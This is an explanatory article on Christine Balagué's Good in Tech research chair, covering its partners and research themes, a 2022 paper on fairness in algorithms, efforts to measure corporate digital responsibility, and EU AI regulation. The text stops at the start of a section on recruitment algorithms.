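# Christine Balagué and the Good in Tech research chair on responsible digital innovation

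## Christine Balagué and how the Good in Tech chair was set up

Christine Balagué is a French management scholar who studies the ethics and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). She is a professor at Institut Mines-Télécom Business School, a public business school outside Paris. In 2019 she founded Good in Tech, a research chair that the school set up with Sciences Po, the Paris university of social sciences, under the Fondation du Risque. The chair's subject is responsible digital innovation, which means developing digital products and services while taking account of their effects on people, society and the environment. Researchers connected with the chair have since studied whether engineers can build fairness into an algorithm, how to measure a company's digital responsibility, and what European law can do about AI and online platforms.

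### From social networks to the ethics of algorithms

Balagué came to AI ethics from marketing and statistics. Her CV, *Christine balague*, lists a management degree from the business school ESSEC (1987), a master's in econometrics and statistics from ENSAE (1993), a diploma in marketing and strategy from Paris-Dauphine (2000), a doctorate in management from HEC Paris (2005), and the *habilitation*, the French qualification for directing research, from Nanterre (2013). Much of her research models why consumers share things on social networks, how information travels there, and how people make a connected object such as a smartwatch part of daily life.

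Balagué had run two research chairs before Good in Tech. The first, on social networks, ran from 2013 to 2015 with a budget of €900,000 and studied how information spreads and what motivates users. The second, from 2016 to 2019, added the Internet of Things (everyday objects that collect and send data) and modelled the behaviour of patients as well as consumers. It had €580,000, with money from the appliance maker Seb, the medical device company Medtronic and, for one year, Huawei. Good in Tech was also a three-year programme, and she came to it with experience of running company-funded research.

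Balagué also worked on public policy. In 2013 she became vice-president of the French Digital Council, which advises the government and whose members are appointed by the French president. Her CV gives both 2015 and 2016 as the year she left; *Christine Balagué*, a profile by the Carnegie Endowment, the American think tank where she was later a nonresident scholar, gives 2016. The council's reports in those years covered e-health, digital inclusion, platform neutrality and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Judging by their titles, her talks had turned to the ethics of algorithms by 2017, often in health care, and in January 2019 she gave one called "The challenge of responsible AI".

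### What a chair is, and who founded this one

A French research chair is a fixed-length programme led by named academics, usually with some company funding, whereas in English a chair is usually a professor's post. École Polytechnique, in *Une Chaire*, describes it as a multidisciplinary programme of research and teaching that meets both scientific and industrial concerns. The number of backers varies widely. Télécom SudParis' *Our chairs* lists one on personal information with several partners, including the bank BNP Paribas and the telecoms company Orange, and one on digital creativity with a single consulting firm.

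Good in Tech drew on four teaching institutions. Balagué came from the business school, which contributed management research. Sciences Po took part through its School of Management and Innovation, and the engineering schools Télécom Paris and Télécom SudParis contributed computer science and engineering. Balagué justified this mix in *Good in Tech*, a launch interview in the institute's online magazine, I'MTech. She argued that existing research on the ethics of technology had plenty of hard science but little human science, and that a chair strong in human science could study how companies govern themselves and how users react to technology. The Fondation du Risque hosted the chair. The launch notices name the foundation without describing its tasks. In French chairs, a foundation commonly receives and manages the sponsors' money.

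Balagué co-directed the chair at its launch with Marie-Laure Salles-Djelic, then dean of the School of Management and Innovation, according to Institut Mines-Télécom's *3 IMT Schools establish Good in Tech Chair*. A later page, Institut Louis Bachelier's *Good In Tech*, lists the sociologist Dominique Cardon as the Sciences Po member of the scientific team, alongside Balagué.

### From chair to network, 2019 to 2025

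The Good in Tech name was in use before the chair was created. Balagué's CV lists a talk on recommendation systems at a Good in Tech seminar in April 2019. Institut Louis Bachelier, a French research institute that lists the foundation's programmes, dates the chair's creation to 27 May 2019. The public launch followed on 12 September.

Balagué planned a three-year programme, from 2019 to 2022. Good in Tech continued beyond that, since Institut Louis Bachelier gives an end date of 31 March 2025, but the entry has no renewal date to show when or how it was extended. The name also changed. In *seminars of the good in tech chair*, from Balagué's laboratory, LITEM, a September 2021 webinar on digital advertising still came from the "chair". In LITEM's *Les webinaires mensuels de la Chaire Good in Tech*, the invitation to a January 2023 conference came from the "Good in Tech research network".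 That page's title still includes "Chaire", so the new name seems to have been used alongside the old one.

It is unclear whether Good in Tech is still active in 2026. The latest dated evidence is Institut Mines-Télécom Business School's *2025 Sharing Information on Progress (SIP) Report* (2025), published that September, about six months after the chair's recorded end. It lists Ahmad Haidar as a postdoctoral researcher "within" the chair, in connection with a conference prize that he and Balagué won for an article on the risks of generative AI in the media. The programme may still have been running, or Haidar may have been finishing work started under it. The school calls Balagué a co-founder of the network, while Risk.net's *Christine Balagué*, a biography written after 2024, calls her its "founder". Neither describes her as its current leader.

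### The companies behind it

Seven companies or organisations appear as partners at one time or another, and the lists do not match.

| Occasion | Source | Partners named |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the launch conference, 2019 | Institut Mines-Télécom | CGI, Fabernovel |
| Launch announcement, September 2019 | Institut Mines-Télécom | AG2R La Mondiale, Afnor, CGI, Danone, Fabernovel, Sycomore AM |
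| Launch interview, 2019 | I'MTech | Afnor, CGI, Danone, Fabernovel, Sycomore |
| CV entry for 2019–2022 | Balagué | The six in the launch announcement |
| Later programme page | Institut Louis Bachelier | Artefact, CGI |

The conference notice, Institut Mines-Télécom's *Good in Tech Chair*, also lists the Louis Bachelier Institute as a supporter. In the launch announcement, the institute referred to five companies but named six. The extra one is probably AG2R La Mondiale, an insurance and pensions group. Balagué did not include it among the five partners she named in the interview, but she did list it on her CV, so it may have joined while the institute was preparing the announcement.

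Only CGI, an IT services company, is on every list. By the later page, the insurer, the standards body Afnor, the food company Danone, the consultancy Fabernovel and the asset manager Sycomore had left, and Artefact, a data and AI consultancy, had joined. It is unclear when each one left. Afnor, Danone and Sycomore could all have used a measure of digital responsibility in their own work, while the two later partners, CGI and Artefact, both sell digital services.

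Balagué told I'MTech that the partners opened their data to the researchers, provided use cases and helped them understand the economic problems companies face. The institute described the companies as supporting the chair, which normally includes funding in this format. Balagué's CV gives exact budgets for the two earlier chairs but no figure for this one.

### Four themes

The research programme has four themes. Institut Louis Bachelier lists the planned methods by discipline, not by theme, so the matching of methods to themes below is partly an inference.

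Balagué wanted to measure how responsible a digital innovation is. She started from corporate social responsibility (CSR), the policies by which companies answer for their social and environmental effects. She observed that most companies had such a policy by 2019, but that few of its indicators covered digital innovation, although every sector was developing AI or connected objects. The wider idea is corporate digital responsibility, a company's responsibility for the effects of its data and digital technology. The researchers planned to define the concept, break it into dimensions and build a scale with econometrics and structural equation models. These models use answers to several survey questions to estimate something that can't be observed directly, such as a user's trust, and then test how it relates to other variables. Balagué had already used them to study connected objects. The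 researchers promised to produce a set of indicators and a way of measuring them.

Making technology responsible by design means building in properties such as transparency, explainability and non-discrimination from the start. Balagué said in the interview that algorithms are often opaque and can be biased, and that the companies developing them do not always consider this. Her examples were recruitment algorithms, facial recognition and American social media, which she said treated users differently by political opinion or skin colour. The research question was which mechanisms make users trust a system. Computer scientists and engineers were to write new algorithms for AI and the Internet of Things to make the technology easier to explain and less discriminatory. One of Balagué's doctoral students, Jean-Marie John-Mathews, was working on how to make recommendation algorithms interpretable,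 and this line of work later led to a paper on fairness.

**Possible futures.** This theme concerned the kind of society people want in a digital world. The programme text contrasts a plurality of futures with the "singular destiny" of Silicon Valley's transhumanism, the belief that technology will carry human beings past their biological limits. To encourage public discussion, Balagué planned conferences for students of Sciences Po and the Mines-Télécom schools, and others for the general public. Researchers would describe a technology as if it were already ordinary and ask how it would change health care or online shopping. The intended output was debate, but nobody said what a successful result would look like, so this theme is the hardest to judge.

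On governance, Balagué wanted to know whether companies, the state or Europe should make sure that technology is responsible, and in particular whether companies that build responsibility into their products would achieve more than international regulation does. The social scientists' methods of interviews, surveys and observation inside organisations fit this theme best. In 2019 the chair was still only considering whether to write policy papers, which Balagué described as scientific articles meant to inform political and industrial choices. Her main aim across all four themes was to publish in the best scientific journals.

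Balagué presented the right level of governance as an open question, but Institut Louis Bachelier says the research on this theme aims to find what is needed to "defend and develop" a European model. The programme also assumes that responsible technology wins over users and so makes markets grow, a claim that its own surveys would have to test. None of this rules out good research, but the programme began with a position as well as with questions.

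The network later had fewer research themes, and possible futures no longer had a separate heading. *Good In Tech*, in the business directory Motherbase, reproduces a description of the network with only two lines of research, "Data, algorithms and society" and the digital responsibility of organisations.

### A European model, and three sectors

The chair's founders wanted Europe to lead in developing an alternative to the American and Chinese approaches to technology, centred on sustainability, responsibility and trust. They left the two rival models largely undefined. Balagué was more measured in the interview than the programme text, saying that China was less interested in these issues but granting that major American institutions were working on them. Her evidence that Europe could have influence was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which in her view had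 changed how people in Silicon Valley worked. This example concerns the reach of European law and does not show that European companies build more responsible products. She also said that responsibility must not slow innovation down.

The programme gave priority to health, mobility and work because researchers in the chair were already studying them and because they matched the priorities of the 2018 Villani report on France's AI strategy, which the government commissioned from Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. Of the three subjects, Balagué herself mainly studied health. During the chair's early years she managed projects on mobile applications for adolescents with diabetes and on how telemedicine affects health professionals. Her CV has much less on mobility, apart from talks such as one in 2020 on trust in the smart city, and almost nothing on work.

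The network also funded work outside the three sectors, some of it by researchers other than Balagué. One example is "Cognitive assemblages", a 2022 article by Valentine Crosset and Benoît Dupont in the journal *Big Data & Society*. Crosset was a postdoctoral researcher working on content moderation at the Sciences Po médialab, a digital research laboratory. The article is about how platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter use algorithms to find and limit violent extremist material. Crosset and Dupont found that moderation depends on a shifting and rather improvised arrangement of people and machines, in which older surveillance methods are used alongside newer automated ones, and knowledge about which content or users are risky builds up across the whole arrangement. If they are right, an auditor who examined only the algorithm would miss much of how a platform makes its decisions.

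## Can fairness be designed into an algorithm?

Balagué was working on a fairer algorithm before the chair formally existed. In April 2019 she gave a seminar talk on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which products to show a customer. The talk, *Towards incorporating ethics in recommendation systems* (Balagué and Rochd, 2019), was joint work with El Mehdi Rochd, a researcher at the same business school. They compared the fairness of several methods on a dataset from the entertainment industry and planned to add equity criteria to a new model of their own. That June, at a marketing science conference in Rome, they presented a new recommender that was meant to be fairer than the existing methods without performing worse, in *Towards using responsible artificial intelligence in product recommender systems in marketing* (Balagué and Rochd, 2019). The abstract has no figures and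 does not specify the fairness measure or which customers would benefit, so it does not show how much fairer the new system was.

Three years later, "From Reality to World", by Jean-Marie John-Mathews, Dominique Cardon and Balagué, took a sceptical view of this kind of work. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2022 with support from the chair. Engineers can make an algorithm meet a chosen definition of fairness, but the three authors are more interested in where the definition comes from and whether the people the algorithm judges can dispute it.

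### Fairness as a quantity

Fair machine learning is the technical field that defines fairness as a measurable quantity and adjusts algorithms to meet it. Most of its definitions compare groups. Suppose a lender uses an algorithm to approve or refuse loans. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate for women and men:

P(approved | woman) = P(approved | man)

Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among the applicants who would repay:

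P(approved | woman, creditworthy) = P(approved | man, creditworthy)

Equalised odds also requires that, among applicants who would not repay, the lender mistakenly approves the same share of women as men. Other definitions concern individuals. Counterfactual fairness, for example, requires that an applicant's result stay the same if her gender changed and nothing else about her did. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) report 109 proposed metrics in *I think this is fair*, with more than 20 in wide use.

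An algorithm usually can't satisfy every fairness metric at once. If 80% of male loan applicants and 60% of female applicants would repay, a lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, meeting equal opportunity but failing demographic parity. Engineers therefore have to pick a metric first. They can then alter the training data, add the metric as a constraint while the algorithm learns, or adjust the decisions afterwards, such as by giving each group its own cutoff score. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, a fairly literal example of "responsible by design", lets a user try all of these methods and compare the results.

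### Reality and world

The 2022 paper takes its framework from the French sociologist Luc Boltanski. Boltanski uses "reality" to mean the social order that institutions keep stable through shared categories, such as gender, qualifications and job titles. The "world" is "everything that happens", including whatever those categories leave out. In a reality test (*épreuve de réalité*), such as a competitive exam, a sports contest or a job interview, people's abilities are assessed under accepted rules.

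In Boltanski's framework, people can criticise a reality test, such as an entrance exam, in two ways. A "realist" critic accepts the usual social categories and uses them to show that the result is unfair, for example that the exam favours children from privileged families. A "radical" critic objects to the categories themselves, arguing that they are artificial and miss what is particular about each candidate.

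John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué treat an algorithm that ranks people as a reality test with three spaces. The *observed space* is the input data, which for a hiring algorithm might be gender, qualifications and past jobs. The *hypothesis space* contains the qualities the algorithm is supposed to judge, such as competence and motivation. The *decision space* holds the scores or choices it produces. Databases don't record motivation directly, so the designer has to find data to stand in for it. A critic can then ask whether the substitute is reasonable, and whether black and white candidates of equal competence get different results.

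Two credit datasets show when this kind of checking is possible. The German dataset, a standard benchmark, covers 1,000 past applicants, 700 with good credit and 300 with bad. It has 20 variables, most of them split into a few categories, such as job, which runs from unemployed to highly qualified. Anyone can read the list, object to a variable and compare the groups.

The second dataset comes from a 2019 study of Chinese loan applicants by Lu, Zhang and Li. It records what people bought online, when, at what price and for whom, along with their call histories, app use, GPS movements, social media posts, followers and likes. Each of these traces means very little alone, but a model may combine tens of thousands of them into a score that nobody can link to a specific quality, such as a steady income. A refused applicant then has no explanation to challenge, and the designer may not know what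 the score measures either.

### What a correction can miss

The three authors call the standard methods "realist fairness engineering" because the methods keep the institutional categories and only change how outcomes are shared among them. One objection is that a correction between two groups can make things worse within one of them. The numbers below are invented and cover only creditworthy applicants to a lender that wants to meet equal opportunity.

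| Creditworthy applicants | Number | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 140 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| All women | 200 | 110 (55%) | 140 (70%) |
| Better-off women | 100 | 65 (65%) | 95 (95%) |
| Poorer women | 100 | 45 (45%) | 45 (45%) |

The lender lowers the cutoff score for women until 30 more of them get loans. Savings raise the score in this example, so all 30 come from the better-off group. The metric is now perfect, at 70% for both sexes, but the gap between better-off and poorer women has grown from 20 percentage points to 50. If poorer women had been closest to the cutoff, they would have gained the loans instead. The 2022 paper, which takes the point from earlier research by Speicher and colleagues, says only that corrections *may* widen such gaps.

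The authors also object that broad categories hide people who belong to several of them, and that engineers calculate the metrics on historical data, which may differ considerably from the population the algorithm is later used on. Bias also has social causes that no change to the code can fix. They give the example of a mostly male team of data scientists who are trying to make a hiring algorithm less discriminatory towards women, but whose own practices may still discriminate.

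Making an algorithm fairer can also make it less accurate. Place of residence often correlates with race, so an employer could make a hiring algorithm fairer by leaving it out. But if residence also correlates with skills, the predictions get worse. Companies tend to care more about performance, so the authors expect them to correct little unless a binding rule requires it. Balagué and Rochd were more optimistic in their abstract, where they promised more fairness with no loss of performance. Both views can be right, since some algorithms can be made fairer with little loss of performance and others can't. But the authors' view does count against the chair's founding assumption that responsible technology pays for itself by attracting users.

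### Adding more data

If categories are too crude, one remedy is to collect more detailed data. Lu, Zhang and Li found that phone and mobility records made credit scoring fairer to people with lower incomes and less education. Other researchers have proposed gathering extra information about borderline candidates. Still others train a neural network to predict the outcome but not gender or race, so that its internal representation of a person contains as little information as possible about either.

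John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué call this the "radical response" because it seems to give radical critics what they asked for. The critics object that the categories leave out the world, and the response is to put more of the world into the computer. The three researchers think this confuses world with reality. However many traces a company collects, the algorithm is still a test that ranks people and distributes opportunities, and its operators now justify it by the richness of the data instead of by a principle that anyone could examine.

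The authors connect this with what Boltanski calls complex or managerial domination, in which those in charge answer criticism by continually changing the test in ways only experts can follow. A candidate whom an algorithm rejects because of her facial expressions and shopping habits will struggle to sue, since she can't tell which group she belongs to or how the employer treated its other members. The authors fear a two-tier society in which some people learn how to get round the rules and others can't even criticise them.

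### The critical space

Their own proposal is a "critical space" alongside the algorithm, where people use its behaviour to work out new categories and then argue about them. They illustrate it with an imaginary hiring algorithm that takes in interview videos and purchase records, and predicts which candidates will have the best evaluations two years after joining. The work has four steps:

1. The participants break down the objective. They ask what a "good" candidate is, who decided that, and whether it means hard-working, pleasant or competent.
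2. They experiment on the algorithm, for example by changing a candidate's purchases and seeing whether the decision changes.
3. They repeat the experiments, with visualisation tools, until a stable pattern appears. In the example, the algorithm selects too many people who smile in the interview, and those who smile and also buy impulsively turn out to be bad employees. "Smiling impulse buyers" is now a category that people can discuss.
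4. They debate whether an employer may properly use this category. They might survey the people in the training data to find out who the smiling impulse buyers are in terms of age, gender or background.

End users, data scientists, ethicists and product managers would all take part, possibly with outside auditors or an ethics committee. The authors call this a shared responsibility model. They argue that nobody can hold a designer responsible for a decision without a stable and meaningful account of what caused it, which the new categories are supposed to supply. They set conditions for the process but deliberately don't specify which categories it should produce. They also don't say who decides when participants disagree, or who is responsible for a harm that everyone missed.

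The hiring example is an easy case because the mistake it uncovers harms the employer, who would want to correct it anyway. A harder test would be a case in which the company wrongly rejects a group of people and would gain nothing by spending money to correct the mistake.

The authors describe their approach as mainly speculative, and the paper reports no trial of it. The approach also depends on tools for exploring the inside of neural networks, which they considered promising but still experimental. They were building one such tool, the AI Autopsy Platform, to examine AI systems after ethical incidents.

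### How fair machine learning could reply

A fairness metric doesn't require inputs that people can interpret. To check equal opportunity, an auditor has to know each applicant's group, the lender's decision and whether the applicant would repay, regardless of whether the score came from 20 variables or a million clicks. Lenders only see repayment from the people they approved, but that is a problem with either dataset. In the Chinese study, for example, Lu, Zhang and Li could report a benefit for people with lower incomes and less education only because they had information on income and education. The 2022 paper therefore overstates the difficulty when it says that without a hypothesis space it is "very difficult" to verify unfairness towards a category of people.

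Fair machine learning methods can also address the example of the two groups of women. An auditor who splits the women by income will easily see the 50-point gap. Researchers already measure fairness for combinations of characteristics, and a metric called conditional statistical parity compares groups after accounting for a legitimate factor such as loan size.

This leaves the authors with a narrower but still good argument. Auditors can find gaps only between the categories they thought to record, so they can't split the women by income unless someone has thought of income first. When the inputs are behavioural traces, the people who lose out may share no trait that already has a name. An audit of outcomes also doesn't tell a refused applicant why she was refused.

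### Can affected people do the judging?

The critical space requires people without technical training to examine an algorithm and say what would be fair. Two recent studies, both using the German credit data, suggest that they can, at least on simple systems. In the first, Luo, Nakao and colleagues analysed the choices of 26 people with no AI expertise, who decided which variables mattered for fairness, which metric suited each one and how much unfairness they would accept. Experts usually look at age, gender and foreign worker status in this dataset, but the participants together picked 19 of its 20 variables, and 15 people were concerned about whether an applicant had a telephone. None of them chose demographic parity as a metric. They were also stricter than experts, mostly tolerating deviations of less than 6%, where experts commonly allow 10% or 20%.

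The researchers left out of their analysis four other participants who thought about fairness in terms of what information the model should use, because the study was about outcomes. This is a small example of a problem criticized in the 2022 paper, that a test's categories can have no place for some objections.

In a follow-up study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to write their own fairness criteria with the help of an interactive tool. Of the 47 criteria they wrote, only 15 applied an existing metric unchanged, while 18 were rules about which data the model could use or how much weight each variable could have. One person wanted to protect unskilled workers, and some wanted to protect applicants with more than two dependants. This supports the researchers' claim that people will come up with categories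 beyond the legally protected ones if they get the chance.

It also shows why experts need to be involved. Ten of the criteria banned certain variables, such as gender, from the training data. That often fails because other variables can carry the same information, as place of residence does for race.

Both studies used a simple statistical model in which anyone can look up the weight of each variable, so neither tested the harder case. Luo and colleagues note that more complex models would need additional explanation techniques. The participants were judging what Boltanski would call reality, whereas the critical space is for systems built on traces of what he calls the world. Sessions were also long, at about 110 minutes in the first study and 95 in the second, with a researcher present throughout. Luo and colleagues say the first study's one-to-one format would not scale.

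It is also unclear how much lay judges would add to a technical audit. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop in which 16 people looked for AI harms to queer communities. It reports harms that the participants identified but does not compare them with the results of a technical audit of the same systems.

People find it harder to agree on fairness metrics than to choose them individually. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), an earlier credit-rating study, 18 people first chose metrics alone and then negotiated in three groups of six. The groups had some trouble settling conflicts and usually compromised by combining several metrics. Such a compromise may satisfy everyone in the group and still give the engineer requirements that no algorithm can meet at the same time.

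The options on offer also affect the answer, so whoever runs a critical space will influence its conclusions by drawing up the list. In *Negotiating AI fairness*, which cites the 2022 paper as a way of bringing lay views into AI ethics, Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) had 48 people rank four quantities that a system might equalise between groups. For financial decisions, participants preferred equal true positive rates, a definition known as equal opportunity. Luo and colleagues offered a longer list, and their participants most often chose counterfactual fairness, which was not among the four. Equal approval rates did badly in both studies, although researchers have studied that definition more than any other.

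Gibin and colleagues also interviewed 29 experts and held six workshops with groups at risk of discrimination. They concluded that the main obstacle is the power of those who build the systems to decide who takes part and what happens to the results. One interviewee had found that lenders wanted AI to be systematic, while bank clients wanted it to be compassionate about their circumstances. A critical space inside a bank would have to settle that disagreement on the bank's premises and with the bank's data. John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué expect companies to do little to correct themselves without a binding mechanism, and companies would probably be no more willing to act on what a critical space found.

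## Measuring whether companies innovate responsibly

Companies' social responsibility reports often include their carbon emissions and the share of women among their managers, but rarely the number of their algorithms tested for bias. Balagué described this gap to I'MTech in 2019, and the chair promised to fill it with new indicators. In its programme text, Institut Louis Bachelier added a "scale of responsible digital innovation".

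An indicator is usually a figure from a company's own records, such as the share of its algorithms it has audited. A scale is a questionnaire in which people rate several related statements, and researchers combine the ratings into a score.

### How researchers build a scale

To measure responsible digital innovation, the chair's researchers would have had to define it, split it into dimensions, write questionnaire items for each one, survey people, and check that the items measured those dimensions. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2025) took all these steps for corporate digital responsibility as consumers see it, in *Scale Development and Validation of Corporate Digital Responsibility*. They defined it as a customer's perception that a company is committed to behaving ethically and serving customers' interests while making money from digital technology.

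| Step | Evidence or participants | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Interview people and read the literature | 20 interviewees in China, 491 publications | 46 |
| Merge or drop overlapping items | The research team | 38 |
| Rate each item for clarity and relevance | 8 industry experts, 4 academics | 30 |
| First survey | 323 valid responses | 24 |
| Second survey, to check the dimensions | 578 valid responses | 24 |
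| Third survey, to test links with trust and reputation | 456 valid responses | 24 |

The first survey shows whether people's answers group together as the researchers expect. The usual technique, factor analysis, treats each answer as

answer = loading × dimension + error

where the loading is the strength of the link between the item and the dimension. Suppose customers' ratings of a company's data storage and of its data collection rise and fall together, but separately from their ratings of its app's reliability. The first two items then probably belong to one dimension, privacy, and the third to another, quality. On standardised scores, a loading of 0.7 means that the dimension accounts for about half of the variation in the answers (0.7² = 0.49). In the first survey, every item that Yang and colleagues kept had a loading above 0.7.

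Such groupings can appear by chance, so researchers test them on new answers. Yang and colleagues split the second survey at random, looked for dimensions in one half and tested them on the other. A model with six dimensions fitted much better than one with a single general dimension. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.035, which met the researchers' target of below 0.05. The simpler model's was 0.126.

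The six dimensions are transparency about prices and data, privacy, the quality of digital products, remedy when a customer suffers a loss, accessibility (help with understanding and using the products), and inclusion of all kinds of users.

These statistics show that the items fit together, but not that the researchers chose the right dimensions. The interviewers asked directly about likely dimensions taken from the literature, so it is not surprising that the same ones emerged. They also asked about companies' use of algorithms, which was probably the seventh dimension in their original list, but the final scale has no separate dimension for it. Balagué's main worry was opaque and biased algorithms, so this scale would not have met her needs.

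In Germany, Hoffmann, Jobst and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer‐Perceived Responsible Innovation*, started from an existing theory. It has four dimensions:

- anticipation, or thinking ahead about a technology's possible benefits and harms
- inclusion of the people it may affect
- reflexivity, or developers' critical awareness of their own work
- responsiveness, or changing course in the light of what they learn

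The team, most of whom work in Kiel, collected 53 items from the literature, existing scales, interviews and AI-assisted writing. After experts reviewed the items, a preliminary study with 242 people cut the list to 20. A first main study with 240 people cut it to 16, and a second with 326 people confirmed the result. Across the project, participants judged AI image generators, cultured meat, robotaxis and emotional support robots.

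Both scales measure what consumers think of a company, so neither fills the gap that Balagué described. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that consumers cannot observe a firm's internal innovation process and rely on signals of responsibility. Customers can tell whether an app is easy to use, for example, but not whether its developers thought about possible harms. A company with good publicity could therefore score higher than one that innovates more responsibly.

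### What the chair delivered

The first sign of a result from the chair is a conference paper, "A framework for responsible digital innovation". Balagué's CV, *Christine balague*, lists it at the Digital Transformation Society conference in Paris in May 2023. An article with almost the same title, and probably from the same project, followed in the *Journal of Innovation Economics & Management*. For this article, Haidar and Balagué (2025), in *A framework to implement Responsible Digital Innovation*, drew on 18 interviews with companies and proposed five dimensions:

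1. the company's strategy for responsible digital innovation
2. digital innovation that is responsible by design
3. organisational challenges and key performance indicators
4. digital responsibility towards end users
5. catalysts, presumably the things that help a company change

They divided these into 25 sub-dimensions and illustrated them with company practices.

The framework could help a manager find out what to work on, but it would be hard to turn into a score. Strategy and design are things a company does, while challenges and catalysts are conditions that hinder or help it. A company with more challenges isn't more responsible, so adding up ratings across the five dimensions would make little sense. The third dimension includes performance indicators, so measurement is one of a responsible company's tasks under the framework, but the company still needs to know which indicators to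 use.

Eighteen interviews are a reasonable basis for proposing dimensions, and Yang and colleagues used only slightly more. But so few interviews can't show how common a practice is, or whether the 25 sub-dimensions form five groups. The groups may still have been changing. The second dimension is responsibility by design in the article, but "digital-specific challenges" in the summary of Ahmad Haidar's 2024 doctoral thesis in Grafiati's *Academic literature on the topic 'Responsible Digital Innovation'*. A survey could have helped to settle the grouping.

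In the thesis's three other studies, Haidar reviewed 27 declarations on AI ethics, proposed a framework for responsible AI and analysed 858 incidents involving the risks of generative AI, but did not build a scale. He found that the declarations often lacked tools for putting their principles into practice. *L'innovation numérique responsable pour un monde plus durable* (Balagué and Haidar, 2025) defines responsible digital innovation and argues that it could improve companies' sustainability practices, though many obstacles remain. The chair has produced a definition and a set of dimensions, but no known validated scale or set of indicators ready for use in company reports.

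Balagué knew how to build a measure of this kind. In a 2019 study listed among her publications in Institut Louis Bachelier's *BALAGUE Christine*, she and Zeling Zhong surveyed 505 users of smart connected objects. They measured how far people had made a device their own, using six sub-dimensions that included knowledge, control and a feeling of ownership. Companies are probably harder to survey, because the researchers would need hundreds of managers to answer frankly about their own employer, and managers have a reason to give flattering answers.

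The indicators may also have been harder to design than the 2019 plan suggested. In Polytechnique Insights' *CSR: why overly simplistic indicators can be misleading*, researchers argue that companies should study what changes because of a digital product, not just attribute a fixed share of environmental damage to it. A videoconferencing company, for example, would count the electricity its servers use and also find out whether its calls replaced flights or were extra calls. It can't learn the latter from its electricity bills. The researchers recommend open methods, so that other people can see the assumptions behind a result.

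### One industry: digital advertising

The chair also examined responsibility in the digital advertising industry. Marion Seigneurin, Balagué and Kevin Mellet wrote the report *Responsible digital advertising*, which Institut Louis Bachelier summarises. They interviewed about twenty researchers and people from advertising agencies, advertising technology companies, platforms, self-regulatory bodies and associations. The interviewees were already involved in responsible advertising, so they probably knew more about what committed companies do than about ordinary practice. Consumers were not among the groups listed, although some of the associations may have represented them.

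The report covers four points of tension. Algorithms choose who sees an advertisement, so they can keep job or housing offers from some groups. Targeting raises privacy problems because it depends on data that people may not want to share. Some formats, such as autoplay videos, interrupt what people are doing. Advertising also has an ecological impact, since computers use electricity to select, send and display each advertisement.

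A company can do better on one of these points and worse on another. An advertiser that replaced personally targeted banners with untargeted videos would need less personal data but would probably use more energy. Likewise, an auditor checking whether an algorithm shows fewer job advertisements to women needs to know which users are women. A single score for responsible advertising would hide such trade-offs and would depend on how much weight its designers gave each point.

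Seigneurin, Balagué and Mellet set out to review existing good practices and recommendations. According to the institute's summary, which does not list the recommendations, they thought self-regulation could make existing initiatives more prominent and so help them change the whole industry. This is more optimistic than the 2022 paper on fairness, in which Balagué and her co-authors expected companies to correct little unless a binding rule required it. Some of the difference may come from the advertising report's interviewees, who included self-regulatory bodies and companies that had already chosen to act.

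### Does responsibility win customers?

Balagué made a commercial argument to companies that were reluctant to act, telling I'MTech that consumers accept a technology more readily the more responsible it is. Her example was the European market for connected health devices, which was growing more slowly than expected because, she said, people were reluctant to let companies use their data. If she was right, a manufacturer that handled data better should sell more devices. But people may also have found the devices too expensive or not very useful.

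Balagué, Camille Vansimaeys and Lamya Benamar later published a survey of 954 people with chronic diseases about their use of the internet, mobile apps and connected devices. They grouped respondents with similar habits. In the survey, 8.9% regularly used all three technologies, 19.1% regularly used the internet and apps, and the other 72% were only casual internet users.

The two more connected groups felt more empowered, knew more about their treatment and were more committed to their doctors. The three groups did not differ in how well they followed their treatment, how confident they were about managing their health or how much they trusted their doctor.

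The survey is consistent with Balagué's remark about a slow market, but it doesn't test her explanation. The researchers compared heavy and light users of technology, but a test would need to compare more and less responsible products. A casual internet user might distrust connected devices, have no need for them or never have heard of them. The survey also wasn't designed to test the chair's ideas in practice, since the team presented results from the same 954 people in September 2019, the month of the chair's public launch.

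A June 2022 conference paper came closer to the question. Judging by its title, it was about how consumers' views of the ethics of machine learning affect whether they make AI systems part of their lives. Balagué's CV lists the paper without any results.

The best evidence for her claim comes from Hoffmann and colleagues in Kiel. In their first two main studies, participants' ratings of how responsibly developers had acted predicted whether the participants would adopt the innovation. In a third study, with 288 people, the ratings also predicted avoidance and boycotting. Surveys like these leave the direction of cause uncertain, because someone who already likes robotaxis may also think well of the companies that make them. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 214 people and found that varying the responsible activities changed the ratings, which supports a causal link from those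 activities to how responsible a company seems.

The Yang team did not measure adoption, but in their third survey, people who rated a company one standard deviation higher on digital responsibility trusted it about half a standard deviation more, and identified with it more by about the same amount. Trust and identification were in turn linked to a better reputation. However, the team measured reputation by asking whether the company was respected, successful and ethical in its *digital responsibility*. People who had just rated a company as digitally responsible were likely to agree, so the wording of the questions may have produced some of this link.

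The 2025 studies support the claim that people are more willing to use a technology if they believe its developers are responsible. Balagué's claim was broader, that consumers buy technology that really is more responsible. To test her claim, a company could improve how a device handles data, tell only some potential customers about the change and compare sales. If only the informed group bought more, the company would have gained from being seen as responsible, and a competitor might get the same benefit from advertising alone.

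## AI rules, online platforms and the public debate

In 2019 Balagué told I'MTech that the chair would study whether companies that build responsibility into their technology achieve more than international regulation does. The European Union (EU) had no law specifically on AI at the time, but it has since adopted the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which sets out the duties of online platforms. Balagué has looked at both approaches, reporting on interviews with people who design recruitment algorithms and helping to compare the EU's draft AI law with recorded incidents.

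### What designers of recruitment algorithms do

Balagué's slides *De l’éthique de l’IA à la future régulation de l’IA act* summarise 20 interviews with designers of recruitment algorithms at start-ups and large companies. The algorithms compare CVs with job offers, then score or rank the candidates. Balagué prepared the slides between 2022 and 2024, while the AI Act was still a proposal.

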